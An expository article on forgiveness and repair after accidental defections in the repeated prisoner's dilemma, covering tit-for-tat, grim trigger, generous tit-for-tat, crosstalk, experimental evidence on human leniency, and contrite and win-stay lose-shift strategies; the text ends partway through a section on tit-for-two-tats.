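# Forgiveness and repair after an accidental defection in repeated cooperation games

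## The repeated game and how one mistake spreads

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard mathematical model of cooperation between two parties who meet repeatedly. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both players score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repetition can sustain cooperation because each player sees what the other did and can respond in a later round.

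Retaliating against a defection can be risky when players make mistakes. Suppose two players have cooperated for a long time and one defects by accident. The other retaliates, and the first may then retaliate in turn. The rules the two players follow determine whether they return to cooperation, how long that takes and how much payoff they lose in the meantime. Some rules that seem sensible when no one makes mistakes do badly once mistakes occur.

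### The game and its payoffs

A player who defects against a cooperator receives the temptation payoff T = 5, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S = 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R = 3, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P = 1. Robert Axelrod used these numbers in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and much of the later literature kept them. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The repeated game also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, steady cooperation earns each player 3 a round, slightly more than the average of 2.5 from taking turns.

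The donation game is a simpler member of the family. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the partner receives a benefit b, with b > c > 0. Two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone cooperator loses c while the partner gains b. Each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on their own move and a part that depends only on the partner's, so cooperating costs c whatever the partner does. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) calls payoffs of this kind additive. The payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 are not additive, because cooperating costs 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

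A self-interested player defects in a single round. The same holds when both players know the number of rounds in advance, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore usually leave the end open and use a discount factor δ, which is the weight of the next round relative to this one or, equivalently, the probability that there is a next round. A payoff of x in every round adds up to x/(1 − δ). At 3 points per round and δ = 0.9, unbroken mutual cooperation is worth 3/0.1 = 30 points.

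### Accidents, and the policies that meet them

Axelrod noted that his basic model omits, among other things, the difficulty of carrying out a choice and uncertainty about what the other player just did. These omissions correspond to two kinds of error. In an implementation error, a player intends one move but makes the other, and both players see the move actually made. In a perception error, a player makes the intended move but the partner sees the opposite one. The two players then remember different histories, and each can believe the other defected first.

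A third kind of accident is the forced defection, in which an experimenter deliberately overrides a single move of an agent that would have cooperated, then observes what follows. This gives clearer evidence about recovery than random noise does. If each of the two players slips in 1% of rounds, a slip occurs about once every fifty rounds, and another may occur before the pair has dealt with the last. A later slip can also end a run of retaliation by chance, which makes a pair that cannot recover look as if it can. Defections that agents choose are even worse evidence, because an agent that chose to defect may well have had a less cooperative policy, or a less cooperative history with its partner, than one that did not.

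An experimenter who creates the accidental defection by overriding one move knows who defected and when, and knows that the pair was cooperating until then. The experimenter can also run the same pair from the same point without the override for comparison. The natural measure is recovery time, the number of rounds from the accidental defection to the next round of mutual cooperation.

Either player can end the cycle of retaliation. The injured player can forgive, which means cooperating again after the partner has defected. The offender can repair the damage, most simply by accepting one retaliation without answering it. Axelrod illustrated both with the example of a Soviet mobilisation in Eastern Europe that NATO answers with its own. NATO might respond with slightly less than it faced, or the Soviets might realise that NATO's response does not call for another step from them. *How to Cope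 with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) calls the corresponding changes to a reciprocating strategy generosity (for forgiveness) and contrition (for repair).

A memory-one policy depends on both players' moves in the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's. A reactive policy ignores the player's own move, so it needs only two probabilities: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The degree of forgiveness in a reactive policy is q. A reactive policy cannot include repair, because a player that ignores its own last move cannot distinguish a retaliation it provoked from an unprovoked defection.

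Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, defend this seemingly severe restriction to short memories with experiments in which people struggled to remember their partners' past moves, and with findings from behavioural economics that rules based on the last interaction describe most human play well.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known reactive policy, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It is written as (1, 0) in the two-number notation and (1, 0, 1, 0) in the four-number notation. Grim trigger cooperates only while neither player has defected. Its memory-one form, (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

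### One defection, round by round

Suppose players A and B cooperate for two rounds, then A defects by mistake in round 3. The table shows each player's move, with the payoff in brackets.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, A | C (3) | C (3) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) |
| Tit-for-tat, B | C (3) | C (3) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) |
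| Grim trigger, A | C (3) | C (3) | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) |
| Grim trigger, B | C (3) | C (3) | C (0) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) |

Under tit-for-tat, B responds to A's mistake in round 3 by defecting in round 4, while A copies B's cooperation from round 3 and cooperates. In round 5, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation. They keep alternating like this forever, because each player retaliates once for every defection it receives, and each retaliation is itself a defection. Axelrod calls this the echo effect. The players now take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round, which is less than they would get from mutual cooperation, as the condition on R requires.

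A perception error starts the same alternation. If A cooperates in round 3 but B sees a defection, B defects in round 4 and A defects in return in round 5. In this case, B makes the first real defection.

Grim trigger is worse. Both players defect from round 4 on, because the rule responds to any defection, including a player's own mistake. (Some authors define the rule to respond only to the partner's defections, in which case A cooperates for one more round and mutual defection starts a round later.) Recovery time is infinite for both pairs, but grim trigger does much more damage. At δ = 0.9, counting from the round of the mistake, cooperation would have given each player 30 points. Under tit-for-tat, the player who slipped gets 26.3 and the partner gets 23.7. Under grim trigger, they get 14 and 9.

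### Tit-for-tat under steady noise

A single mistake followed by perfect play is an idealisation. If errors continue, a new one can return a pair that is alternating defections to cooperation, or move it into mutual defection. Without errors, two deterministic policies end up in a fixed loop of moves. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) estimates that when implementation errors occur at a small rate e, the pair needs on the order of 1/e rounds to escape this loop. The long-run result depends on how much time the pair spends in each outcome.

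A game between two tit-for-tat players, A and B, can be modelled as a Markov chain. Its states are the four possible outcomes of a round, CC, CD, DC and DD, with A's move first, and the chances of the next outcome depend only on the present one. Suppose that in each round each player independently makes the wrong move with probability ε, whether they intended to cooperate or defect. A player then cooperates with probability 1 − ε if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability ε if the partner defected. Each entry in the table is the product of the two players' probabilities, with the present outcome on the left and the next one along the top.

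| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

The large entries, (1 − ε)², are for rounds in which nobody errs, when CC stays CC, DD stays DD, and CD and DC change places. Each column contains the same four terms, which add up to [(1 − ε) + ε]² = 1. So if all four outcomes have probability 1/4 in one round, each has probability 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 in the next as well. Every entry is positive, and Baek and colleagues point out that such a chain has only one distribution that stays the same from round to round. The pair settles into it from any starting point, so the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3.

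Two tit-for-tat players copy each other's last move, so A's move in round 1 becomes B's in round 2 and A's again in round 3. B's opening move passes back and forth in the same way. The match therefore consists of two independent sequences of moves. A mistake switches one sequence from cooperation to defection, or the reverse, and the sequence stays that way until another mistake switches it back. If mistakes in both directions are equally likely, each sequence is cooperative half the time, and both are cooperative at once a quarter of the time.

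The symmetry matters because if slips only turned cooperation into defection, each thread would switch to defection once and stay there, and the pair would end in permanent mutual defection at 1 point a round.

In Axelrod's first tournament, two random players averaged 450 points each over 200 moves, also 2.25 a move. In the long run, two reciprocators who make rare mistakes do no better than two players choosing at random. In the donation game they earn (b − c)/2, half the value of steady cooperation.

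The result does not depend on the error rate ε. Making mistakes rarer delays the damage but doesn't reduce the eventual share of rounds that go wrong. This fits Molander's (1985) finding, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. A pair that has started to alternate returns to mutual cooperation only by luck, which takes about 150 rounds on average at an error rate of 1%.

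All this assumes a long game. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) explains that when δ is below 1, the opening moves still affect the average payoff. Two tit-for-tat players open by cooperating. With a 1% error rate, their discounted average payoff is about 2.90 a round at δ = 0.9, where a game lasts ten rounds on average and most games end before either player makes an error. At δ = 0.99, it falls to about 2.53.

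Grim trigger hardly cooperates under the same noise. In its memory-one form, a pair can return from mutual defection to mutual cooperation only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round. At a 1% error rate, they cooperate with each other in 0.5% of rounds and average about 1.04 points per round. Baek and colleagues call a strategy a self-defector if its rate of cooperation with itself goes to zero as errors become rare, as grim trigger's does, and a self-cooperator if that rate goes to one. Win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), is a self-cooperator, although it differs from grim trigger in only one entry. Tit-for-tat is neither, because its rate is one half at every error rate ε.

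This weakness also affects whole populations. Baek and colleagues simulated 100 players who could use only deterministic reactive policies, made errors 1% of the time and tended to switch to policies that earned more. Tit-for-tat could invade a population of defectors. Unconditional cooperators, who do not get into feuds with each other, could then displace tit-for-tat, but defectors overran the unconditional cooperators. In the case Baek and colleagues illustrate, the population spent 61.9% of its time in unconditional defection.

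### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Tit-for-tat's reputation comes from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Game theorists submitted fourteen programs to the first, and Axelrod matched each program with every other, with a copy of itself and with a random player, in games of 200 moves. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504.5 points a game, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. The second tournament drew sixty-two entries from people who knew the results of the first, and tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed good performance to four properties: a successful program did not defect first, it retaliated when the other player defected, it returned to cooperation afterwards, and its behavior was easy for the other player to understand.

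Grim trigger has the first two of these properties but lacks the third. It came seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, noted that it did worst of the 39 programs in the second tournament that never defected first. Some opponents defected occasionally to test whether defection would be punished. Grim trigger responded by defecting for the rest of the game, and those opponents eventually stopped cooperating.

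The programs' moves went through as intended, and each program saw correctly what the other had done. Two tit-for-tat players therefore had no mistakes to echo, and each scored exactly 600. Only entries that defected unprovoked could expose the problem. Johann Joss had entered a version of tit-for-tat that defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. To an ordinary tit-for-tat player, these defections were no different from slips that only ever turn cooperation into defection, and the match went as the two threads predict. In Axelrod's table, tit-for-tat scored 225 points and Joss's program 230, barely above the 200 that each would have earned if both had defected throughout.

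Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving Fortran code running again. In 25,000 error-free reruns, tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time, so its original victory was likely but not certain. The researchers then introduced errors that flipped 1% of intended moves. Average cooperation across the field fell from 75% to 65%, the ranking changed substantially, and tit-for-tat lost first place.

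One program that finished above tit-for-tat under noise, by Otto Borufsen, plays much like it but has extra routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections. It had come third in the original tournament, where such routines were rarely needed. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is a little unfair to the 1980 entrants, because many of them would probably have included some form of forgiveness or error correction had they known that moves could go wrong. A high rank under noise also doesn't prove that a program recovers well. The noisy tournament's winner cooperated in only 61% of its moves, less than the field's average and tit-for-tat's 70%.

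## Forgiving at random: generosity and its limit

A player who reacts only to the partner's last move, without randomizing, has four possible policies. Always defect, (0, 0), never produces cooperation. Anti-tit-for-tat, (0, 1), plays the opposite of the partner's last move, so two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and it always cooperates with a partner who always defects. Always cooperate, (1, 1), returns a pair to mutual cooperation in the round after an accident, but a partner can defect in every round and collect 5 points each time. Tit-for-tat, (1, 0), punishes every defection, but a pair that uses it recovers from an accident only if another mistake happens to restore cooperation.

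Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat, and showed that a player can do this without inviting exploitation. The player follows tit-for-tat but, with probability q, cooperates regardless of what the partner did. The player therefore always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability q after a defection. This is the reactive policy (1, q), also called generous tit-for-tat.

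### One number, two jobs

Suppose both players use (1, q) and A defects by mistake in round 3. In round 4, A cooperates because B cooperated, and B forgives with probability q. If B retaliates instead, B is the only defector in that round, so in round 5 B cooperates for certain and A forgives with probability q. Exactly one player decides whether to forgive in each round until one does and mutual cooperation returns. Recovery therefore takes one round with probability q, two rounds with probability (1 − q)q, and so on, with a mean of 1/q. At q = 1/3, the mean is three rounds, more than half of recoveries take at most two, and fewer than 2% take more than ten.

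One generous player is enough to end a feud, though it takes longer than with two. If a (1, 1/3) player's partner uses plain tit-for-tat, the generous player has a chance to forgive only every other round. Recovery then takes five rounds on average if the tit-for-tat player slipped, and six if the generous player did.

The same q also determines how often deliberate defection is punished, since the player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q. At q = 0.5, recovery takes two rounds on average and half of all defections go unpunished. Lowering q to 0.1 punishes 90% of defections but lengthens the average recovery to ten rounds. A player who sees only the partner's last move cannot set recovery time and punishment separately, because accidental and deliberate defections look the same.

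The table shows the trade-off under the standard payoffs. The third column gives the average payoff per round when two players with the same q each make the wrong move in 1% of rounds. The last two columns assume no mistakes and give what a partner earns per round by always defecting or by alternating between defection and cooperation, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

| q | Mean recovery time | Payoff with a copy, 1% errors | Partner who always defects | Partner who alternates |
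|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | never | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 1/3 | 3 rounds | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2 rounds | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 1 round | 2.99 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

A low probability of forgiving gives most of the benefit. Each of the two independent sequences of moves in a tit-for-tat match is cooperative only half the time, however small the error rate ε is. When players forgive a defection with probability q, a sequence still leaves cooperation with probability ε but returns to it with probability of about q. It is therefore cooperative roughly q/(q + ε) of the time, which approaches 1 as errors become rare. At a 1% error rate, raising q from 0 to 0.1 gains 0.66 points a round, and raising it further to 1/3 gains only another 0.06. A player who expects few accidents and many opportunists has good reason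 to forgive rarely.

### How much generosity a player can afford

The donation game gives the simplest derivation of the limit. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, set it out for two players whose long-run rates of cooperation are x1 and x2. Player 2 uses the reactive policy (p2, q2), so she cooperates with probability p2 after player 1 has cooperated and q2 after he has defected. Her long-run rate of cooperation is therefore

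x2 = p2·x1 + q2·(1 − x1) = q2 + r2·x1, where r2 = p2 − q2.

Wolfe and Plotkin call r2 her degree of reciprocity. It measures how much more often she cooperates after cooperation than after defection. Player 1 receives b whenever she cooperates and pays c whenever he does, so his average payoff is

b·x2 − c·x1 = b·q2 + (b·r2 − c)·x1.

Each extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and brings back b·r2, where r2 is the partner's degree of reciprocity. Cooperating therefore raises the player's payoff if r2 is greater than c/b and lowers it if r2 is smaller. A player who uses (1, q) has a degree of reciprocity of 1 − q, so the partner has a reason to cooperate only if q is below 1 − c/b.

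At exactly q = 1 − c/b, player 1 earns b − c whatever he does, so defecting makes no difference to his payoff. He has a reason to cooperate only if his partner keeps q below this limit.

The limit on generosity also limits how quickly a pair can recover. Since the mean recovery time is 1/q, a generous tit-for-tat pair that deters defection needs at least b/(b − c) rounds on average. This minimum rises as the benefit gets closer to the cost. It is 1.5 rounds if the benefit is 3 times the cost, 3 rounds if it is 1.5 times the cost, and 11 rounds if it is 1.1 times the cost.

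With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the cost of cooperating depends on what the partner does, and the shortcut through x1 and x2 no longer works. A direct comparison does. The next move of a (1, q) player depends only on the partner's last move, so the partner can do no better than follow a fixed rule based on that move. This leaves three patterns of play to compare:

- Cooperating every round earns R.
- Defecting every round earns T when the generous player forgives and P when she does not, for an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).
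- Alternating earns T in the rounds of defection, because the generous player has just seen cooperation. It earns qR + (1 − q)S in the rounds of cooperation. The average of the two is no better than R if T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The highest safe level of generosity is the smaller of the two bounds:

q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

With the standard payoffs, the bound from alternation is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the bound from constant defection is 2/4 = 1/2. The limit is therefore 1/3, which means a mean recovery time of three rounds. A player who tested her policy only against constant defectors would set q too high. At q = 0.4, a constant defector earns 2.6 a round, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation, but an alternator earns 3.1. In the donation game both bounds equal 1 − c/b, so testing against either kind of exploiter gives the same limit.

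The same check works for policies with longer memories, but it involves more cases. For players who recall their partner's last three moves, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) computes the payoffs of all 256 deterministic rules that the partner could base on their own last three moves. It then finds the corresponding limits by requiring that none of these rules earn more than R.

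At the limit, the injured player bears the whole loss from an accident. Suppose two (1, 1/3) players are cooperating and A defects by mistake. Until they recover, A is the lone defector in 1.8 rounds on average, counting the accident, and B in 1.2. A gains 2 points in each of A's rounds and loses 3 in each of B's, so A breaks even, while B loses 3 points overall. A deliberate defection would have had the same consequences, so A's breaking even is the same indifference that defines the limit. A would lose from a slip only if q were lower, which would make the feud longer.

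All these limits assume patient players. The limits are lower when players value future rounds less, because the gain from defecting comes immediately and the punishment comes a round later.

### How generosity spreads, and why it does not last

A generous population can hold off defectors if q is low enough. To study how such a population could arise, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which higher-scoring reactive policies spread (*Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, 1992). According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary, most populations ended in unconditional defection, but occasionally tit-for-tat gained ground and allowed generous tit-for-tat to rise, which then resisted defectors.

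Average payoffs in the donation game explain the order of events. The table gives the row player's payoff per round in a long game where errors are very rare.

| | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | bq |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | (b − c)/2 | b − c |
| Generous tit-for-tat | −cq | b − c | b − c |

Among defectors, a generous player loses cq a round by forgiving people who will defect again. A tit-for-tat player loses almost nothing to them and gains from meeting the occasional fellow reciprocator, so tit-for-tat can grow where generosity cannot. Once tit-for-tat players are common, they lose half the value of cooperation to feuds with each other, and a generous player does better by ending feuds. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, the first generous players outscore tit-for-tat once defectors make up less than three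 quarters of the population. Defectors can return only if bq exceeds b − c, which is the same limit on generosity as before.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, analysed nearly this trio mathematically, as a simplified version of a computer experiment with 100 reactive strategies. Their population contains defectors, players who almost always copy their opponent's last move, and generous players. Each type's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. They found that the population's possible resting points appear and disappear as q changes, so whether generous players can become established depends on how generous they are.

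Generous cooperation is the exception, and Sigmund told Discover magazine that he did not want to suggest it was the usual outcome. Later work by Lorens Imhof and Nowak showed that it is also temporary if mutation keeps introducing new strategies. In the process described in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, each new mutant can come from anywhere in the space of strategies, and its probability of taking over a finite population depends on how well it does against the residents. Populations under this process cycle indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases instead of staying at generous tit-for-tat.

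The cycle begins when everyone uses (1, q) and errors are rare. A mutant with a higher q then earns almost the same as the residents, because there are few defections to forgive. The average q can therefore drift past the limit by chance, and at that point defectors invade. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* describes the same drift from tit-for-tat towards unconditional cooperation.

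Other families of strategies produce a similar cycle. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) studied extortioners, who make sure they never earn less than their partner while giving the partner an incentive to cooperate, and compliant players, who make sure they never earn more. In large populations, extortioners appeared for a time and helped the population move from selfishness to compliance, much as tit-for-tat helps a population move to generosity. Compliance did not last either. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) argues, however, that mutation can raise the overall level of cooperation.

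### When one quarrel spills into another

So far each pair has played in isolation. A player with several partners may carry a grievance from one game into another, by confusing who did what or by taking one person's defection out on someone else. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models both with a single number, the crosstalk rate γ. Before each move, a player has probability γ of responding to their most recent game, even if it was with another partner.

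Reiter and colleagues placed one constant defector among conditional cooperators. If the cooperators used tit-for-tat, any amount of crosstalk eventually turned all of them into defectors, on any network. An ordinary implementation error disrupts only the game where it occurs, but with crosstalk, players can retaliate against bystanders, who then retaliate in turn.

Generosity stopped the spread. In a group of 16 with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, where everyone played everyone else, the cooperators earned more on average than the defector for crosstalk rates up to 0.41. When the players stood in a circle and each played only two neighbours, the limit rose to 0.85, because a player with two partners is more likely to have just played the current one, in which case a mix-up does no harm.

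Reiter and colleagues conclude that crosstalk requires stronger forgiveness, but their calculations also show that it lowers the limit on how forgiving cooperators can be. Without crosstalk or errors, q = 0 gives the cooperators their largest advantage over the defector. As γ rises from zero, the best q rises too, because forgiving players do not pass the defection on to others. Meanwhile, the highest q at which cooperators still match the defector's payoff falls. It is 2/3 for two players with these payoffs, and 1/3 in the fully connected group when γ reaches 0.41. Once crosstalk is frequent enough, nobody can keep defection from spreading, and the best q falls again because reducing the defector's payoff matters more.

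Crosstalk helps a group of generous players recover faster from a single accidental defection, because players update their next move more often and every update by a (1, q) player favours cooperation. Recovery takes longer when each player has more partners, and less time when q is higher. The danger comes from a persistent defector, whom a forgiving group cannot distinguish from one who defected by accident.

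Reiter and colleagues let players imitate successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. With b = 10 and a crosstalk rate of 0.5, generous tit-for-tat evolved when players were arranged on a circle or a lattice, but not when every player was connected to every other.

### What people do under noise

Generous tit-for-tat solves a mathematical problem, but people may solve it differently. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated donation games for money. Each round was followed by another with probability 7/8, so matches averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, or about two moves between the two players in an eight-round match. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move,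 not the intended one.

A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only policy that is a best response to itself. The three higher ratios also allow cooperative equilibria. At the ratio of 4, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran treatments with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors.

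Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency and forgiveness separately, whereas a reactive policy combines them in q. Leniency means not punishing a first defection. They looked at matches where both players had cooperated until one defected, and measured how often the other player still cooperated in the next round. Forgiveness, in their narrower sense, means returning to cooperation after punishing. For this they looked at players who had cooperated at first, suffered a defection and then defected themselves, and measured how often those players cooperated in the following round. The table gives percentages from the last four matches of each session.

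| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Cooperation, first round | 54 | 75 | 79 | 76 | 87 | 83 |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 32 | 49 | 61 | 59 | 82 | 78 |
| Leniency | 29 | 63 | 67 | 66 | 77 | 42 |
| Forgiveness | 15 | 18 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 19 |

(Fudenberg and colleagues also give leniency at the lowest ratio as 17%. Either figure is far below the others.)

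People became more lenient when they knew that moves could go wrong. At the ratio of 4, they overlooked 42% of first defections when there were no errors, and 66% to 77% when there were. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was a mistake. Forgiveness after punishment also rose with noise, but stayed well below leniency in every treatment.

Generous tit-for-tat predicts the reverse, that forgiveness should be at least as common as leniency. A (1, q) player overlooks a first defection with probability q. After punishing, the player returns to cooperation with probability 1 if the partner has just cooperated and q if the partner has just defected. Selection accounts for some of the gap. Players who tend to overlook defections rarely punish, so forgiveness is measured mostly among harsher players.

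Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that each player followed one of 20 strategies, with occasional lapses, and estimated the mix of strategies that made the observed moves most likely. Eleven strategies had shares clearly above zero in at least one main treatment. The table gives their shares, in percent, at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 |
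| Tit-for-tat with an opening defection | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Two defections in return for one | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Tit-for-two-tats: one defection after two in a row | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| Tit-for-three-tats: one defection after three in a row | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Two defections after two in a row | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
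| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 |

The last six rows are the lenient strategies, which together account for 18% of players at the lowest ratio and 60% to 63% at the others. A lenient strategy is not always forgiving. At a ratio of 2, the most common strategy was to tolerate two bad rounds and defect for good after a third. A player using it keeps cooperating after an isolated accident, but a run of accidents ends cooperation permanently, as it does under grim trigger.

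Generous tit-for-tat was not among the 20 strategies, all of which are deterministic. In simulated data, the method misclassifies it as tit-for-three-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore extended the method to include random strategies, and concluded that most of the leniency came from players who looked back more than one round. They call this a first step. A separate test supports their conclusion. The partner's move two rounds earlier significantly affected players' choices with noise, but not without it. Most people therefore seem to have forgiven by counting defections rather than at random.

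Matches of about eight rounds are too short to show whether a player who punished for three rounds would have punished forever, so some players in the grim rows may have been willing to forgive eventually. The method can also miss strategies used by fewer than about 5% of players. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful. Success here means a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, which tests a headline effect but not the estimated strategy shares.

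Fudenberg and colleagues simulated what each strategy would earn against the estimated mixture of players, and a lenient strategy came first at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earned the most among the strategies people used, with 29.7 points a match, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Constant defection came first only at a ratio of 1.5. Players seem to have chosen their strategies largely for strategic reasons rather than out of generosity, since those who gave away more money in a separate giving game at the end of the session had not been more lenient.

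Counting defections has a weakness that random forgiveness avoids. A partner who alternates between defection and cooperation never defects twice in a row, so a tit-for-two-tats player never retaliates except after an error. With the standard payoffs, the alternator would earn 4 points a round, compared with exactly 3 against a (1, 1/3) player, who punishes two-thirds of defections at random. For this reason, tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium at any of the four ratios. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* argues that predictable tolerance invites exploitation, but that unpredictable tolerance is difficult to adopt in public policy because random decisions are unpopular.

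Hardly anyone in the experiment exploited this weakness, and the estimated share of alternators never exceeded 1%. Players also did not find strategies that defected first and then played leniently, which at the three higher ratios would have earned more than any strategy people used, by 5.3%, 0.9% and 0.2% as the ratio rose. Some of tit-for-two-tats' success therefore depended on partners who did not look for its weakness, and it might not do as well against opponents who searched for it systematically.

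## Repair that needs memory: contrition, win-stay lose-shift and longer histories

When a partner defects, it matters whether the defection was unprovoked or a response to the player's own defection. A reactive policy uses only the partner's last move, so it cannot tell the two apart. A memory-one policy also uses the player's own last move, but this does not always help. Suppose A defects by accident in round 3, then cooperates in round 4 while B retaliates. An unprovoked defection by B would produce the same outcome in round 4. A memory-one policy choosing A's move in round 5 uses only that outcome, so it cannot take account of A's defection in round 3.

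### Contrite tit-for-tat

Robert Sugden proposed a solution in 1986, and Robert Boyd developed it in 1989. Each player has a standing, good or bad, and both players keep track of both standings. Everyone starts in good standing. A player loses it only by defecting against a partner who is in good standing, and regains it by cooperating once. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player defects if she is in good standing and her partner is not, and otherwise cooperates.

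The table follows two contrite players through A's slip.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | D (slip) | C | C |
| B's move | C | D | C |
| A's standing afterwards | bad | good | good |
| B's standing afterwards | good | good | good |

In round 4, B defects in justified retaliation, and A cooperates because A is in bad standing. In round 5, A does not retaliate, because B's defection was justified. Recovery takes two rounds. Each player scores a total of 5 over rounds 3 and 4 instead of 6, so they share the loss from the accident equally. Under generous tit-for-tat at its limit, the injured player bears the whole loss.

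A player can get much the same behaviour by counting defections. Axelrod describes Bernd Lahno's rule Moderate Envy, under which a player defects whenever her partner has defected more often than she has. After A defects by accident, A has one defection and B has none, so B defects and A cooperates. Their counts are then equal, and both cooperate. Without noise, the rule is identical to tit-for-tat.

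### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift needs no record of who defected first. A player repeats the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If A defects by accident in round 3, A earns 5 and B earns 0, so A defects again and B switches to defection. Both earn 1 in round 4, so both return to cooperation in round 5.

Win-stay lose-shift needs only one round of memory because the offender does not return to cooperation at once. The offender's second defection leads to mutual defection, which looks the same to both players, and both respond by cooperating again. Two players who use this rule always intend the same move, which is to cooperate if their last moves matched and to defect if they differed.

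Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund brought win-stay lose-shift to prominence in 1993 with simulations in which it displaced generous tit-for-tat. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* attributes that success to how quickly two players using the rule correct an error.

Contrition backfires here. If A defects once and then cooperates, B earns 5 by defecting in round 4 and keeps defecting for as long as A cooperates. A has to defect a second time to restore cooperation.

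### Tit-for-two-tats, and the four rules compared

A tit-for-two-tats player defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. She therefore ignores an isolated slip, and mutual cooperation returns in the next round, the fastest recovery possible under any rule. She doesn't need to know whether she provoked a defection, because she doesn't retaliate after just one.

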